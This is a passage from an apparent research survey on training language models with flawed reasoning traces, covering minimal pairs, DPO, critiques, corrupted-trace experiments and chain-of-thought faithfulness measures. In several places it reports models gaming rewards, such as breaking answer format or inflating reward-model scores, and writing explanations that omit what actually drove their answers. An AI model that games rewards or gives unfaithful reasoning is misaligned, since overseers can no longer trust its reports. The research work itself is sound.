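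The two reasoning traces in a minimal pair differ only in the flaw, so no other feature can explain their labels. Unmatched traces differ in other ways too. If the correct example is a geometry proof in twelve formal lines and the faulty one is an answer to a word problem in four chatty lines, the labels also fit the rule that long traces are correct, or that formal ones are. Suppose every trace is described by 20 yes-or-no features, one of which is the actual flaw, and the other 19 are each equally likely to be present or absent. On average, about five of those 19 will also be present in the faulty trace and absent from the correct one, and each will explain the labels as well as the flaw does.

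A learner can still infer the wrong rule from one minimal pair. Labelling "$2x = 4$" correct and "$2x = 16$" incorrect also fits the rule "choose the smaller number". A second pair rules this out, because the same two continuations have the opposite labels after $2x - 6 = 10$. A learner that ignores the equation and always gives each continuation the same label now gets exactly half of the four cases right.

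Training on correct examples alone may do little to make plausible wrong answers less likely. In *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, Hamdan and Yuret (2025) found that such training made correct answers more probable but hardly reduced the probability of plausible wrong ones. They trained a separate component on wrong answers only, and compared the probability it gave each candidate answer with the probability given by the component trained on correct answers. The added component mainly lowered the scores of plausible wrong answers.

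### Where the mistakes come from

The easiest flawed traces to collect are a model's own. A developer samples many solutions from the model and keeps those with a wrong final answer. These contain mistakes the model makes, so they are worth correcting. But checking the final answer doesn't show where the reasoning went wrong, and it misses bad reasoning that reaches a right answer. The collection also leaves out any mistake this model doesn't make.

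Someone can instead insert an error into a correct trace. This gives an exact minimal pair and a known position for the error, but the collection contains only the kinds of mistake that someone thought of. Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, had a model invent the mistakes. They trained it by reinforcement learning with this reward:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 + \lambda_r r_{\text{rm}} + \lambda_c r_{\text{cot}} & \text{well formatted, wrong answer} \\ \lambda_c r_{\text{cot}} & \text{well formatted, right answer} \\ -1 & \text{badly formatted.} \end{cases}$$

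Here $r_{\text{rm}}$ is the score from a reward model trained to prefer correct solutions, $r_{\text{cot}}$ is another model's rating of the reasoning, and the $\lambda$s are weights. The reward is highest for a convincing solution with a wrong answer.

The reward model gave these invented solutions scores close to those of correct ones, but gave mostly negative scores to wrong answers from ordinary sampling. According to a language model that sorted the mistakes, the sampled solutions mostly contained logical errors, while the invented ones mostly relied on false facts or misquoted theorems within an otherwise coherent argument. A training set of invented solutions would therefore teach more about false premises than about invalid inference. They are also plausible only by the reward model's standard, and the method does not record where their errors are.

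The mistakes people make in places like homework and withdrawn proofs show which errors they find tempting, such as cancelling digits. These mistakes matter most for a verifier that will judge arguments written by people, but they are hard to collect because people tend to publish the finished version and discard failed drafts. In their survey of training data, Li and colleagues describe a similar loss in recordings of software agents, where cleaned-up successes omit the failed actions and retries. A collection of human mistakes also lacks errors that hardly any person would make, such as writing "there are 2 days in a day" on the way to a correct answer.

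### Preferring one continuation to another

The most direct use of a marked mistake is to train a verifier to recognise it. If the verifier gives a step probability $p$ of being correct, and the label $y$ is 1 for a correct step and 0 for a faulty one, the usual penalty is

$$-y \ln p - (1-y)\ln(1-p).$$

A verifier that gives "$2x = 16$" a probability of 0.9 receives a penalty of 2.3, and one that gives it 0.2 receives 0.22. These penalties change only the verifier.

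A method called direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the generator itself on pairs. Let $y^+$ be the preferred response to problem $x$ and $y^-$ the rejected one. Let $\pi(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the generator writes $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ the same probability before training. The loss for the pair is

$$-\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right),$$

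where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $\beta$ is a setting. The loss falls as the generator comes to favour $y^+$ over $y^-$ more strongly than it did at the start.

In a minimal pair, the shared opening contributes the same amount to both terms and cancels, so only the probabilities of "$2x = 4$" and "$2x = 16$" remain. With two unrelated traces, nothing cancels, so training favours every step in the preferred trace, even any bad ones, and disfavours every step in the rejected trace, even the good ones.

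In *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro write new problems and solutions in the style of GSM8K and MATH, then trained two 7-billion-parameter models on increasing amounts of this data. When the models imitated the solutions, the error rate on MATH fell roughly as $D^{-0.05}$, where $D$ is the number of problems, so doubling the data removed only about 3% of the errors. Imitating the trained model's own correct solutions worked as well as doubling the number of problems. But adding more of these solutions for the same problems eventually stopped helping, and on GSM8K it made the results worse. Setlur and colleagues attribute this to bad steps in solutions that reach correct answers.

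They then added wrong solutions, sampling eight for each problem. They used rollouts to find the step in each from which the model was least likely to recover, and cut the solution off there. They trained with DPO, using the cut solution as the rejected response and a correct solution as the preferred one. This did as well as imitation did with eight times as much data. When they paired whole correct solutions with whole wrong ones, DPO did no better than imitation, even after they adjusted $\beta$.

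Setlur and colleagues also prove that if exact minimal pairs share their opening and the preferred step is sampled in a particular way, DPO has the same optimum as imitating every step with a weight of $e^{A/\beta}$. Here $A$ is the step's advantage, the change it makes to the chance of success. With $\beta = 0.1$, a step that raises the chance of success by 0.3 gets a weight of about 20, and one that lowers it by 0.3 gets about 0.05.

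The pairs in most of their experiments only approximate minimal pairs, since the correct solution need not begin the same way as the wrong one. The eightfold gain is therefore stronger evidence for the benefit of locating the mistake than for the benefit of minimal pairs. Because the experiments used rollouts to locate the mistake, the training discourages steps from which this model seldom recovers, whether or not those steps are valid.

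Di and colleagues used DPO on three models already trained with reinforcement learning. With ordinary wrong answers as the rejected responses, the models' averages over seven tests fell by between 0.6 and 4.4 points. With the invented, plausible ones, they rose by between 0.3 and 0.6 points. (The abstract reports an average improvement of 2.03%, but the paper's averages appear to divide the sum of seven scores by eight. The figures here correct for that.) Gains this small could easily be noise, so the experiment is better evidence that easily recognised mistakes can do harm than that plausible ones help. The results also call for caution because the preferred solutions came from the model being trained and the rejected ones from a different model, so any difference in style between the two also predicted which solution was preferred.

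### Writing critiques

A label marks "$2x = 16$" as wrong, but a critique can also explain that the 6 should have changed sign, a rule the learner can apply to other equations. In *Critique Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Yue and Chen (2025) trained models to write such critiques. Given a problem $x$ and a solution $y$ of doubtful quality, training maximised $\log P(c \mid x, y)$, the log-probability of a critique $c$ written by GPT-4o. The 50,000 problems and solutions came from WebInstruct, a collection drawn from educational websites.

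For comparison, they trained the same models to imitate solutions. The table gives average scores on six mathematics tests, in which every model had to solve problems and none had to write critiques:

| Training data | DeepSeek-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.3 | 37.4 | 37.8 |
| WebInstruct's solutions | 16.1 | 20.2 | 35.1 |
| Solutions that GPT-4o approved | 21.8 | 38.2 | 40.4 |
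| Solutions by GPT-4o | 24.0 | 36.8 | 50.4 |
| Critiques by GPT-4o | 27.5 | 48.6 | 57.1 |

Roughly half of WebInstruct's solutions are wrong, and imitating them made all three models worse. Training on critiques of the same solutions improved all three, and by more than training on GPT-4o's own solutions did. Length doesn't seem to explain the advantage, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B still scored 55.2 when Wang and colleagues used shorter critiques. The quality of the critic matters more, since the model scored 52.0 with critiques from the weaker GPT-4o-mini, only slightly above the 50.4 from imitating GPT-4o.

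It is less clear that the flaws themselves were responsible. GPT-4o judged about 56% of the solutions correct, so many of the critiques explain why a solution works. Training separately on critiques of correct solutions and critiques of wrong ones would help separate the two effects. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) compares critics on problems from the 2024 AIME. After one round of correction, scores rose from 23.3% to 33.3% for a model trained on its own critiques and to 40.0% for one trained on critiques by the stronger DeepSeek-R1. The two models differ by two problems out of 30.

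### Making wrong traces less likely

A generator can also learn from wrong traces without correct ones to compare them with. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) had models attempt each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH eight times and checked the final answers. They then trained some models only to make their correct responses more likely, and others only to make their wrong responses less likely.

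A language model computes a number called a logit for every possible next token and converts the logits into probabilities. Suppose a wrong response contains token $y$, which had probability $\pi_y$. Training against that response changes the logits in proportion to

$$\Delta z_y = -\pi_y(1-\pi_y), \qquad \Delta z_v = \pi_v \pi_y \ \text{ for every other token } v.$$

For a correct response, the signs are reversed. The table applies both rules to the opening step of $2x + 6 = 10$, treating each possible step as one token:

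| Step | Probability | Change if "$2x = 16$" is penalised | Change if "$2x = 4$" is rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2x = 16$ (wrong) | 0.50 | −0.25 | −0.15 |
| $2x = 4$ | 0.30 | +0.15 | +0.21 |
| $x + 3 = 5$ | 0.15 | +0.075 | −0.045 |
| Anything else | 0.05 | +0.025 | −0.015 |

Suppose a model can choose between two correct steps and one wrong step. Rewarding one correct step makes the other less likely, while penalising the wrong step makes both correct steps more likely, in proportion to how likely they already were.

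This shows up when a model gets many attempts at each problem. The next table gives the percentage of problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved at least once in 1 or 256 attempts:

| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct responses only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong responses only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
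| Both, by a standard method (PPO) | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| Both, with correct responses weighted at 0.1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

On MATH, the model that learned only from its mistakes did better than the one that learned only from its successes, and its outputs stayed as varied as the untrained model's. The AIME results for 256 attempts follow the same pattern, though the differences are small with so few problems.

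The update rule also shows the method's limits. It penalises every token in a wrong response, including the correct steps before the mistake. Zhu and colleagues point out that tokens with a probability near one change very little, because $1-\pi_y$ is then close to zero, and that this protects things like basic grammar. Correct steps with lower probability don't have this protection. The probability taken from a wrong step goes to alternatives that were already likely, so penalising an invalid step does little to teach the valid one if the model almost never produces it. Zhu and colleagues therefore describe the method as refining a model's existing knowledge, and recommend it for models that are already strong.

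Some researchers train a model to imitate wrong traces as if they were correct. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) report that adding wrong traces to the correct ones improved results on unfamiliar kinds of problem by 5.51%, which they attribute to the many valid steps in the wrong traces. Di and colleagues tried a version of this after reinforcement learning, and it lowered the average score of all three models.

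### The word "not"

All these methods reward a learner for telling good reasoning from bad, however it does so. If wrong traces tend to be shorter, or to contain a certain word, the learner can use that cue instead of judging the reasoning. The best-known case involves a test of informal argument.

*The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues, 2017) introduced a test in which each question gives a claim, a reason for it and two possible warrants. A warrant is the unstated assumption that connects a reason to a claim. One question has the claim "Google is not a harmful monopoly" and the reason "People can choose not to use Google". The right warrant is "Other search engines don't redirect to Google". The wrong one, "All other search engines redirect to Google", would make the same reason support the opposite claim. A simple language model scored at about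 chance on the test questions, and Habernal and colleagues concluded that a system could not solve the task by looking at the words alone.

In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) trained Google's language model BERT on the 1,210 training questions. In the best of 20 runs, it chose the right warrant 77% of the time, close to the 79.8% average for people without training. The result was suspiciously good, because the questions require knowledge about the world, such as what a search engine is, that the training set doesn't supply.

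Niven and Kao found that "not" appeared in just one of the two warrants in 64% of the questions, and that the warrant containing it was correct in 61% of those cases. Choosing that warrant whenever possible, and guessing otherwise, would answer about 57% of the whole dataset correctly. Other common words, such as "is", "do" and "cannot", also gave clues.

They then hid the claim and the reason. This left nothing for a warrant to connect, so the question had no answer. BERT still reached 71% from the warrants alone. Adding the reason raised this to 75%, and adding the claim instead raised it to 73%.

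Finally, they added a second version of each question with the claim negated. If the claim is "Google is a harmful monopoly", the warrant that was wrong becomes right, and vice versa. Every warrant appears once as the right answer and once as the wrong one, so any method that uses only the warrants scores exactly 50%. On these balanced questions, BERT's best run scored 53% and its average was 50%. Niven and Kao concluded that it had "learned nothing about argument comprehension".

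That fairly describes what BERT learned from this training set, but BERT could have learned something different from a better one. They also tried training it on negated questions, and it then scored above chance. They attributed this to cues in the combination of claim and warrant, which balancing one part of the input had not removed.

Today's language models would probably do far better on the balanced questions, but these have been public since 2019, so a model may have seen them in training. A stronger model also doesn't necessarily rely less on cues. BERT depended less on "not" than the simpler models that Niven and Kao tested, because it could use subtler clues. Li and colleagues list recent studies in which superficial features sway language models acting as judges. Di and colleagues ran into this problem while training their model to write plausible mistakes. The model could get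 wrong answers just by breaking the answer format. When they used the reward model's exact scores instead of rounding them, it learned to raise the scores without improving the reasoning.

### Three patterns of argument

Betz, Voigt and Richardson (2020), in *Critical Thinking for Language Models*, offer evidence that examples can teach something more general. They wrote out 71 valid patterns of deductive argument and had a program turn them into English, with many alternative wordings and with terms such as "sister of Anna" or "supporter of Real Madrid". They trained versions of GPT-2 to continue these texts. One training set used only three patterns:

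- modus ponens (every F is a G, and this is an F, so this is a G)
- contraposition (from "every F is a G" to "whatever is not a G is not an F")
- the chain rule (every F is a G and every G is an H, so every F is an H).

Another used eight basic patterns. In the test, a model had to complete the conclusion of an argument, either by supplying only its last term, or by supplying that term together with "not" where needed. Betz and colleagues also counted how often it wrote the exact opposite of the right conclusion:

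| | Last term right | Last term and "not" right | Opposite conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21.4% | 10.7% | 1.5% |
| Patterns absent from training | 85.4% | 60.3% | 16.9% |
| The same, with new topics and wordings | 69.4% | 45.8% | 22.1% |
| Patterns included in training | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.0% |

The middle rows average the models trained on three and on eight patterns. These models scored far above the untrained model, so the training carried over to other patterns. In a test written by hand, the prompt was "Every philosopher is mortal. Hermes is not mortal. Therefore, Hermes..." The largest model trained on the three patterns continued with "is not a philosopher" 100 times out of 100, compared with twice before training.

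However, a surface cue might explain part of this. In all three patterns, the conclusion ends with a term that it has not yet used and that appears only once in the premises. Choosing that term also gives "philosopher" for Hermes. The cue doesn't determine where "not" belongs, which is where the models did worst. On unfamiliar patterns, they wrote the opposite of the right conclusion about eleven times as often as before training. Betz and colleagues found that new patterns were hardest when they involved negation. Several of the longer continuations that Betz posted on the DebateLab site go from the correct conclusion about Hermes to the claim that no philosopher is a philosopher.

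Training also made no difference on two tests of informal argument, the warrant task of Habernal and colleagues and a set of critical-thinking questions from China's civil service exam. It did improve accuracy by 5 to 17 percentage points on a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

Every argument in the training set was valid, so the models never saw a case where no conclusion follows. Given the premises "Every philosopher is mortal. Hermes is not a philosopher," a model that picks the unused term would fallaciously conclude that Hermes is not mortal. These premises and the original ones make a good minimal pair. Betz and colleagues suggest adding correctly diagnosed fallacies to the training set.

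### Testing for surface cues

These experiments suggest four tests for a verifier, or for the data used to train it:

- *Hide part of the input.* Show the verifier a step without the problem. Nobody can judge "$2x = 4$" on its own, so a score above chance means that something about the wording gives the label away.
- *Balance the pairs.* Include the same step in two contexts, one where it is valid and one where it isn't. This removes cues in the step alone, though others may remain in its combination with the context.
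- *Rewrite the traces.* Change the wording but keep the reasoning, and see whether the verdict changes. When Betz and colleagues reworded 100 arguments by hand, their models' accuracy on the last term for unfamiliar patterns fell only from 85.4% to 82.0%.
- *Use new sources.* Test on traces by another author, or on another topic. The reward model of Di and colleagues picked the correct solution in 98.9% of 14,181 pairs drawn from its training problems' source, but in only 81.4% of pairs for problems from MATH. A fall like this may be due to cues that no longer work, to harder pairs or to overlap with the training data, so it calls for one of the other tests.

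The same tests could be used to check whether a verifier of philosophical critiques rewards length or a confident tone, but balanced pairs would be much harder to write. Niven and Kao could reverse the right answer by negating the claim, because every wrong warrant had been designed to support the opposite conclusion. Negating a moral claim seldom turns a bad argument for it into a good argument against it. The writer would instead have to find a context in which the same step is sound, and experts would have to agree that it is.

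## Whether a model learns the reasoning its training traces state

Suppose a training set passes all of these tests, and a generator trained on it answers a question about 16/64 by writing "Divide top and bottom by 16. The result is 1/4." A reader might come to believe three different things about this trace:

- *Validity*: each step follows from the problem and the steps before it.
- *Dependence*: the answer depends on the trace, so the model might have answered differently if it had written something else.
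- *Description*: the trace describes the computation that produced the answer.

A trace that reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by dividing the top and bottom by 16 is valid whatever happened inside the model. But if the model had memorised that 16/64 is 1/4, it would have given the same answer without the trace, and the trace would not describe how it got there. A trace can also accurately describe a computation that doesn't depend on the trace. For example, someone can do a sum in their head and then write down how they did it, and losing what they wrote wouldn't change the answer.

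An answer can also depend on a trace that doesn't describe the computation. *State over Tokens* (2025) distinguishes between a model's tokens, which carry information from one round of its computation to the next, and the text, which is what a reader takes those tokens to mean. In principle, a model could use the token "16" as a private mark for "the answer is 1/4". Deleting that token would then change the answer, even though the model did no division.

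Step labels are judgements of the written text, so they directly show only whether a step is valid. In their survey of training data, Li and colleagues similarly caution that their classification covers what a training example offers a model, not whether the trained model uses it.

Even before today's reasoning models, researchers doubted that a model's written reasoning accurately describes how it reaches its answers. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the right option was always (A). The models then leaned towards (A) on new questions and wrote explanations that didn't mention the pattern. In the same year, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues tested whether models' answers depend on their written reasoning by cutting traces short and inserting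 mistakes. Accuracy sometimes fell, so the models were using at least some of what they had written. Later researchers have changed the training traces to see what the model learns from them.

### Traces from the wrong maze

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained models to find paths through mazes on a 30 by 30 grid. The training traces came from A\*, a standard search algorithm that first explores the cells that seem to lie on the shortest route. Each trace records, in order, when A\* adds a cell to its list of cells to explore and when it finishes with one, along with the distances it calculates for them. A program can replay such a trace and find any illegal step, which nobody can do reliably for pages of ordinary English.

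The models had about 380 million parameters and no earlier training, so they could know nothing about mazes except what these examples taught them. Some learned from 500,000 mazes with correct traces and correct paths. Others learned from the same mazes and paths, but with the traces swapped, so that each maze came with the search of an unrelated one. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 test mazes for which a model found a legal path:

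| Training mazes | Training traces | Mazes without loops | Caves | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | None | 10.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Without loops | Correct | 79.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Without loops | Swapped | 83.3 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Random walls | Correct | 40.8 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Random walls | Swapped | 45.8 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, yet they usually did at least as well as the models trained on correct traces. Their advantage on caves and random walls persisted with a second random initialisation and a second random swap. Training on correct traces didn't guarantee valid output either. In 18.9% of the random-wall mazes solved by the model trained on correct traces, its trace contained an illegal step or didn't match the path it gave.

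In a smaller experiment with 50,000 mazes, accuracy fell when Valmeekam and colleagues swapped some of the traces, then recovered as they swapped the rest. They conclude that it matters more for traces to be consistent than correct. They also trained the models further with reinforcement learning that rewarded only a correct path. After this training, the random-wall model with correct traces solved 89.1% of random-wall mazes, up from 56.2%, but the share of its correct answers that had valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

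This is strong evidence that a model can learn to solve a problem from traces without learning the reasoning in them, but weaker evidence that valid traces are useless. A model that imitates a real search has to write thousands of tokens without an error. About a third of the traces from the models trained on correct searches were too malformed for the program to read, compared with 10% or less from the models trained on swapped traces. Some of the advantage of the swapped-trace models may therefore come from their traces being easier to write.

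The result also looks different in a model that already has general training. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. After training on paths alone, it solved 99.7% of one kind of loop-free maze. On another kind, it scored 78.2% with paths alone, 76.6% with swapped traces and 99.3% with correct traces. The model did worse with swapped traces than with no traces on four of the five test sets. They regard this as largely consistent with their main result, but here the model learned something from correct traces that it didn't learn from swapped ones.

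### Scrambled arithmetic

Two members of the same group worked on a follow-up on school mathematics, *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026). The study used iGSM, a program that generates word problems about invented quantities, such as the number of organs in each manatee in a salt marsh. The program tracks which quantities depend on which, so it can check every step of a solution. The team trained small models from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations and tested them on problems with up to 23.

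In some training sets they swapped the traces between problems, as in the maze experiment. In others they left most of a trace alone but put the words and numbers of its opening sentences in random order. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
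| First 30% scrambled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| Swapped | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

Always answering zero would score about 15%, so the swapped traces were almost useless on hard problems. On easier ones, they were slightly worse than no trace. The model with swapped traces still answered 82% of the familiar problems correctly, as Puduppully and colleagues emphasise, but the last row suggests it did so despite the traces.

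The results for scrambled traces are more surprising. No trace from these models passed the checker, yet light scrambling did not hurt performance, and even the model with 30% scrambling did three times as well on 15-operation problems as the model without traces. A trace can evidently help a model without being readable as an argument, although most sentences in these traces were still in order.

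The model trained only on correct traces also produced more invalid ones as the problems got harder. At 15 operations, 0.5% of its correct answers came with an invalid trace, and at 23 operations 31.6% did. About half of these invalid traces contained no broken sentence or wrong sum. Nearly all of them used the wrong quantity at some step, such as adding one that happened to equal the right one. The answer is then right by luck, as when crossing out the 6s in 16/64 gives 1/4, and a verifier that checks only the arithmetic would miss the error.

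Puduppully and colleagues also explain why models trained on iGSM compute only the quantities needed to answer the question, which iGSM's creators had taken as evidence of planning. Every training problem asks for the last quantity in the chain of dependencies, so the traces fit both "compute what is needed to answer the question" and "compute everything that leads to the end of the chain". To separate these rules, the researchers kept the text of each problem but asked about an earlier quantity. In problems with many irrelevant facts, the share of correct solutions that included unnecessary steps rose from 1.3% to 9.6%, and most of the extra steps led towards the original question. The model had mostly learned the intended rule, but had also learned some of the other. No label on the original traces could have distinguished the two rules, because every step was correct under both.

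### Structure and content

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, damaged traces in a different way. They started with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, and 4,618 long solutions in which another model tries approaches, doubts itself and backtracks. They damaged either the content of the steps or their arrangement, fine-tuned the model on the result, and averaged its accuracy over four mathematics tests:

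| Training traces | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 56.7 |
| Correct traces | 66.3 |
| Traces with wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| 50% of digits replaced at random | 64.2 |
| 70% of digits replaced | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced | 2.7 |
| Words such as "wait" removed | 63.0 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All steps replaced by steps from other problems | 44.5 |

They conclude that a model learns from the structure of a demonstration and that the content of each step hardly matters. Their results do rule out the idea that the model merely learns to use words of self-doubt. Removing every "wait" from the demonstrations barely reduced performance. A model trained on shuffled steps began more than 92% of its responses with words like "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider, and did no better than the original model.

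However, the tests of content are milder than they look. A trace with a wrong answer can consist mostly of correct steps, as in PRM800K. After 70% of digits are replaced at random, about 37% still have their original value, because a random digit matches the original one time in ten. When Li, Cao and colleagues replaced every digit, the model's performance collapsed, perhaps because it learned to write digits at random. Inserting a step from another problem disrupts content as much as structure, since a step about triangles is irrelevant to a question about probability.

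The tests are also small, and three problems on the 2024 AIME account for most of the 3.2-point gap between correct traces and wrong-answer traces. It seems safer to say that a capable model can learn a useful way of working through problems from traces with many local mistakes, as long as each step still relates to the ones before it.

### Why corrupted traces can work

The most natural reading of these experiments is that traces teach a format or a habit of search. This fits the shuffled steps and the unnecessary steps in iGSM. A habit can also be useful in itself, since a model that has learned to check its work will correct some errors even if the checking in its training examples was poor.

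Another reading is that the model already had the skill from its earlier training. Li, Cao and colleagues got much of the improvement by changing fewer than 5% of the parameters. On Olympiad problems, the improved model did about as well as the original did with 2 to 16 attempts and a perfect judge to pick the best. Models that rarely succeeded even with several attempts, such as Llama-3.1-8B, gained little from the same training. In their survey, Li and colleagues likewise conclude that small sets of demonstrations bring out strong behaviour only when the skill is already within the model's reach.

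*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) traces the effect of certain opening words on reasoning to a model's training data. "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces in the late training data of Olmo-3-7B, and editing that data and retraining changed which opening words set off reasoning. A fine-tuning trace may therefore work partly as a cue, which it could do even if its content were incorrect.

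Earlier training can't explain the maze or iGSM results, since those models had none, but the tasks may be too narrow to tell us much about reasoning in general. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect tasks to differ. A transformer, the type of network behind these models, performs a fixed number of operations in sequence for each token. If a problem needs a long series of operations, each using the result of the one before, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. The paper argues that on the most sequential tasks, accuracy depends entirely on the content of the trace, and that no training can change this.

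*Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) supports this picture with experiments on multiplication and dynamic programming, a method that builds a solution from stored results for smaller problems. Removing everything except numbers and symbols from the traces did little harm to performance. On multiplication of five-digit numbers, a model did better when special tokens replaced the written numbers. The intermediate results seem to matter, but the surrounding sentences that a human rater would read may not.

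This explains most of the evidence. Corrupted traces do little harm when the model can already do the task, or on parts of a problem that don't need the missing results. They fail where the model needs those results, as with swapped traces on long iGSM problems. The explanation doesn't account for the maze models trained from scratch, whose accuracy rose from 10% to 83% with swapped traces, even though those traces held no results for the maze in question. The extra tokens may have given the models room to compute something that the text doesn't show.

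### Cutting, editing and replacing

The maze experiment shows what a model can learn from bad traces, but not whether its answer depends on the trace it then writes. Researchers test this by cutting the trace short, replacing it with other text or editing a step, and then checking whether the answer changes.

Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, found a serious flaw in many tests of this kind. Garcia gave Qwen2.5-3B written solutions to GSM8K problems, each ending with a line such as "The answer is 24." Corrupting the last third of each solution lowered accuracy by 76 percentage points. When Garcia removed the answer line and left the rest in place, the same corruption lowered accuracy by only 4 points, which suggests that the first drop came mostly from changing the stated answer, not the reasoning before it.

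In another test, Garcia put a wrong answer line after correct reasoning. Models with about 7 billion parameters got almost nothing right. The effect was much weaker in larger models, and Qwen2.5-32B followed the wrong line only about 1% of the time, so today's largest models may not have this problem. Garcia also found that models seldom settle on an answer early while writing their own traces. A model may therefore work out the answer step by step when it writes a trace, but still copy the last line when given a finished solution.

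Garcia recommends that researchers first check how often the model answers correctly from the question alone, then record where the answer appears in the trace, and corrupt every part of the trace in turn. These checks also matter for interpreting other results. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) reports that replacing the beginning or end of a trace makes the answer harder to predict, while replacing the middle makes it easier. If the traces end by stating the answer, that alone could explain why replacing the end makes the answer harder to predict.

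Even a careful edit to a reasoning step can fail to reveal that the model's answer depends on it. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) compares deleting a step, paraphrasing it and replacing it with filler. The three edits had similar effects, although only the paraphrase keeps the step's content. The paper attributes this to repetition in the traces, which lets the model recover the missing content from other steps. For example, an answer can depend heavily on a calculation that appears twice, even though removing either copy changes nothing.

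*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) provides clearer evidence that some of what models write does not affect their answers. It examines 1,733 traces with a step that had seemed dispensable when the trace was cut. Replacing that step with one from an unrelated trace did not measurably lower accuracy, but the same replacement elsewhere did. The exception was PrOntoQA, a test of logical deduction where each step relies closely on others. Replacing the step there lowered accuracy by 8.8 points.

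### When training rewards only the answer

Many developers train reasoning models with outcome supervision alone. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) measures how this affects the models' traces. The study covers three Qwen2.5 models and Llama-3.2-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle, such as rotating a matrix or finding where two lines cross. Its main results are for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model.

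Their measure of dependence is the causal importance of reasoning (CIR). Let $p_k$ be the probability the model gives its final answer if it has to answer after $k$ tokens of a trace with $T$ tokens. Then

$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T),$$

where JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It is applied here to the chance of giving that answer or not. If the model is as sure of its answer before the trace as after it, CIR is 0. If the probability jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 after four fifths of the trace, CIR is about 0.42, using logarithms to base 2.

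The other measure is the sufficiency of reasoning (SR). Yu and colleagues delete every occurrence of the answer from the trace and have GPT-4o-mini work out the answer twice, once from the question and trace together and once from the trace alone. SR is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. A trace that only announces a plan to "apply each operation in order" should score 0, because nobody could get the answer from it without the question.

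After training, CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR fell on 17. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks, so the model had more or less chosen its answer before it began to write. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

Yu and colleagues then trained the same model to answer without writing a trace. This version did 5 points better on average than the one with traces on tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, but 18 points worse where at least one had ended high. This is good evidence that the low scores are meaningful and that the model had stopped relying on its traces where it didn't need them.

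The first of the two remedies they tested was to fine-tune the model, before the reinforcement learning, on traces by OpenAI's o3-mini with the final answers removed. On eight tasks where both measures had been close to zero, 64 such traces raised the final CIR from about 0.05 to 0.4 and SR from below 0.1 to about 0.65. With 512 traces, SR reached about 0.75. Larger sets also tended to improve accuracy, from about 30% with no traces to between 50% and 63%. A few dozen good traces can therefore affect whether a model uses the reasoning it writes, even though nothing in them refers to the answer's dependence on the reasoning.

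The other remedy was to add CIR or SR to the reward for a correct answer. Rewarding either one generally raised both and left accuracy about the same. A model could raise SR by copying the question into its trace, so Yu and colleagues also scored the traces with any restatement of the question removed. They still found an improvement.

Neither measure tests whether the reasoning is valid. "Write the fraction as 16/64 and cross out the 6s" is enough for a reader to arrive at 1/4, so it would probably get the highest sufficiency score. CIR also depends on when the answer emerges in the trace. If the jump from 0.1 to 0.9 came after one fifth of the trace, because the model solved the problem quickly and spent the rest checking it, CIR would be about 0.11 instead of 0.42, even though the answer would depend just as much on the opening steps. A generator rewarded for CIR might therefore learn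 to delay its conclusion.

### Tying the labels to the computation

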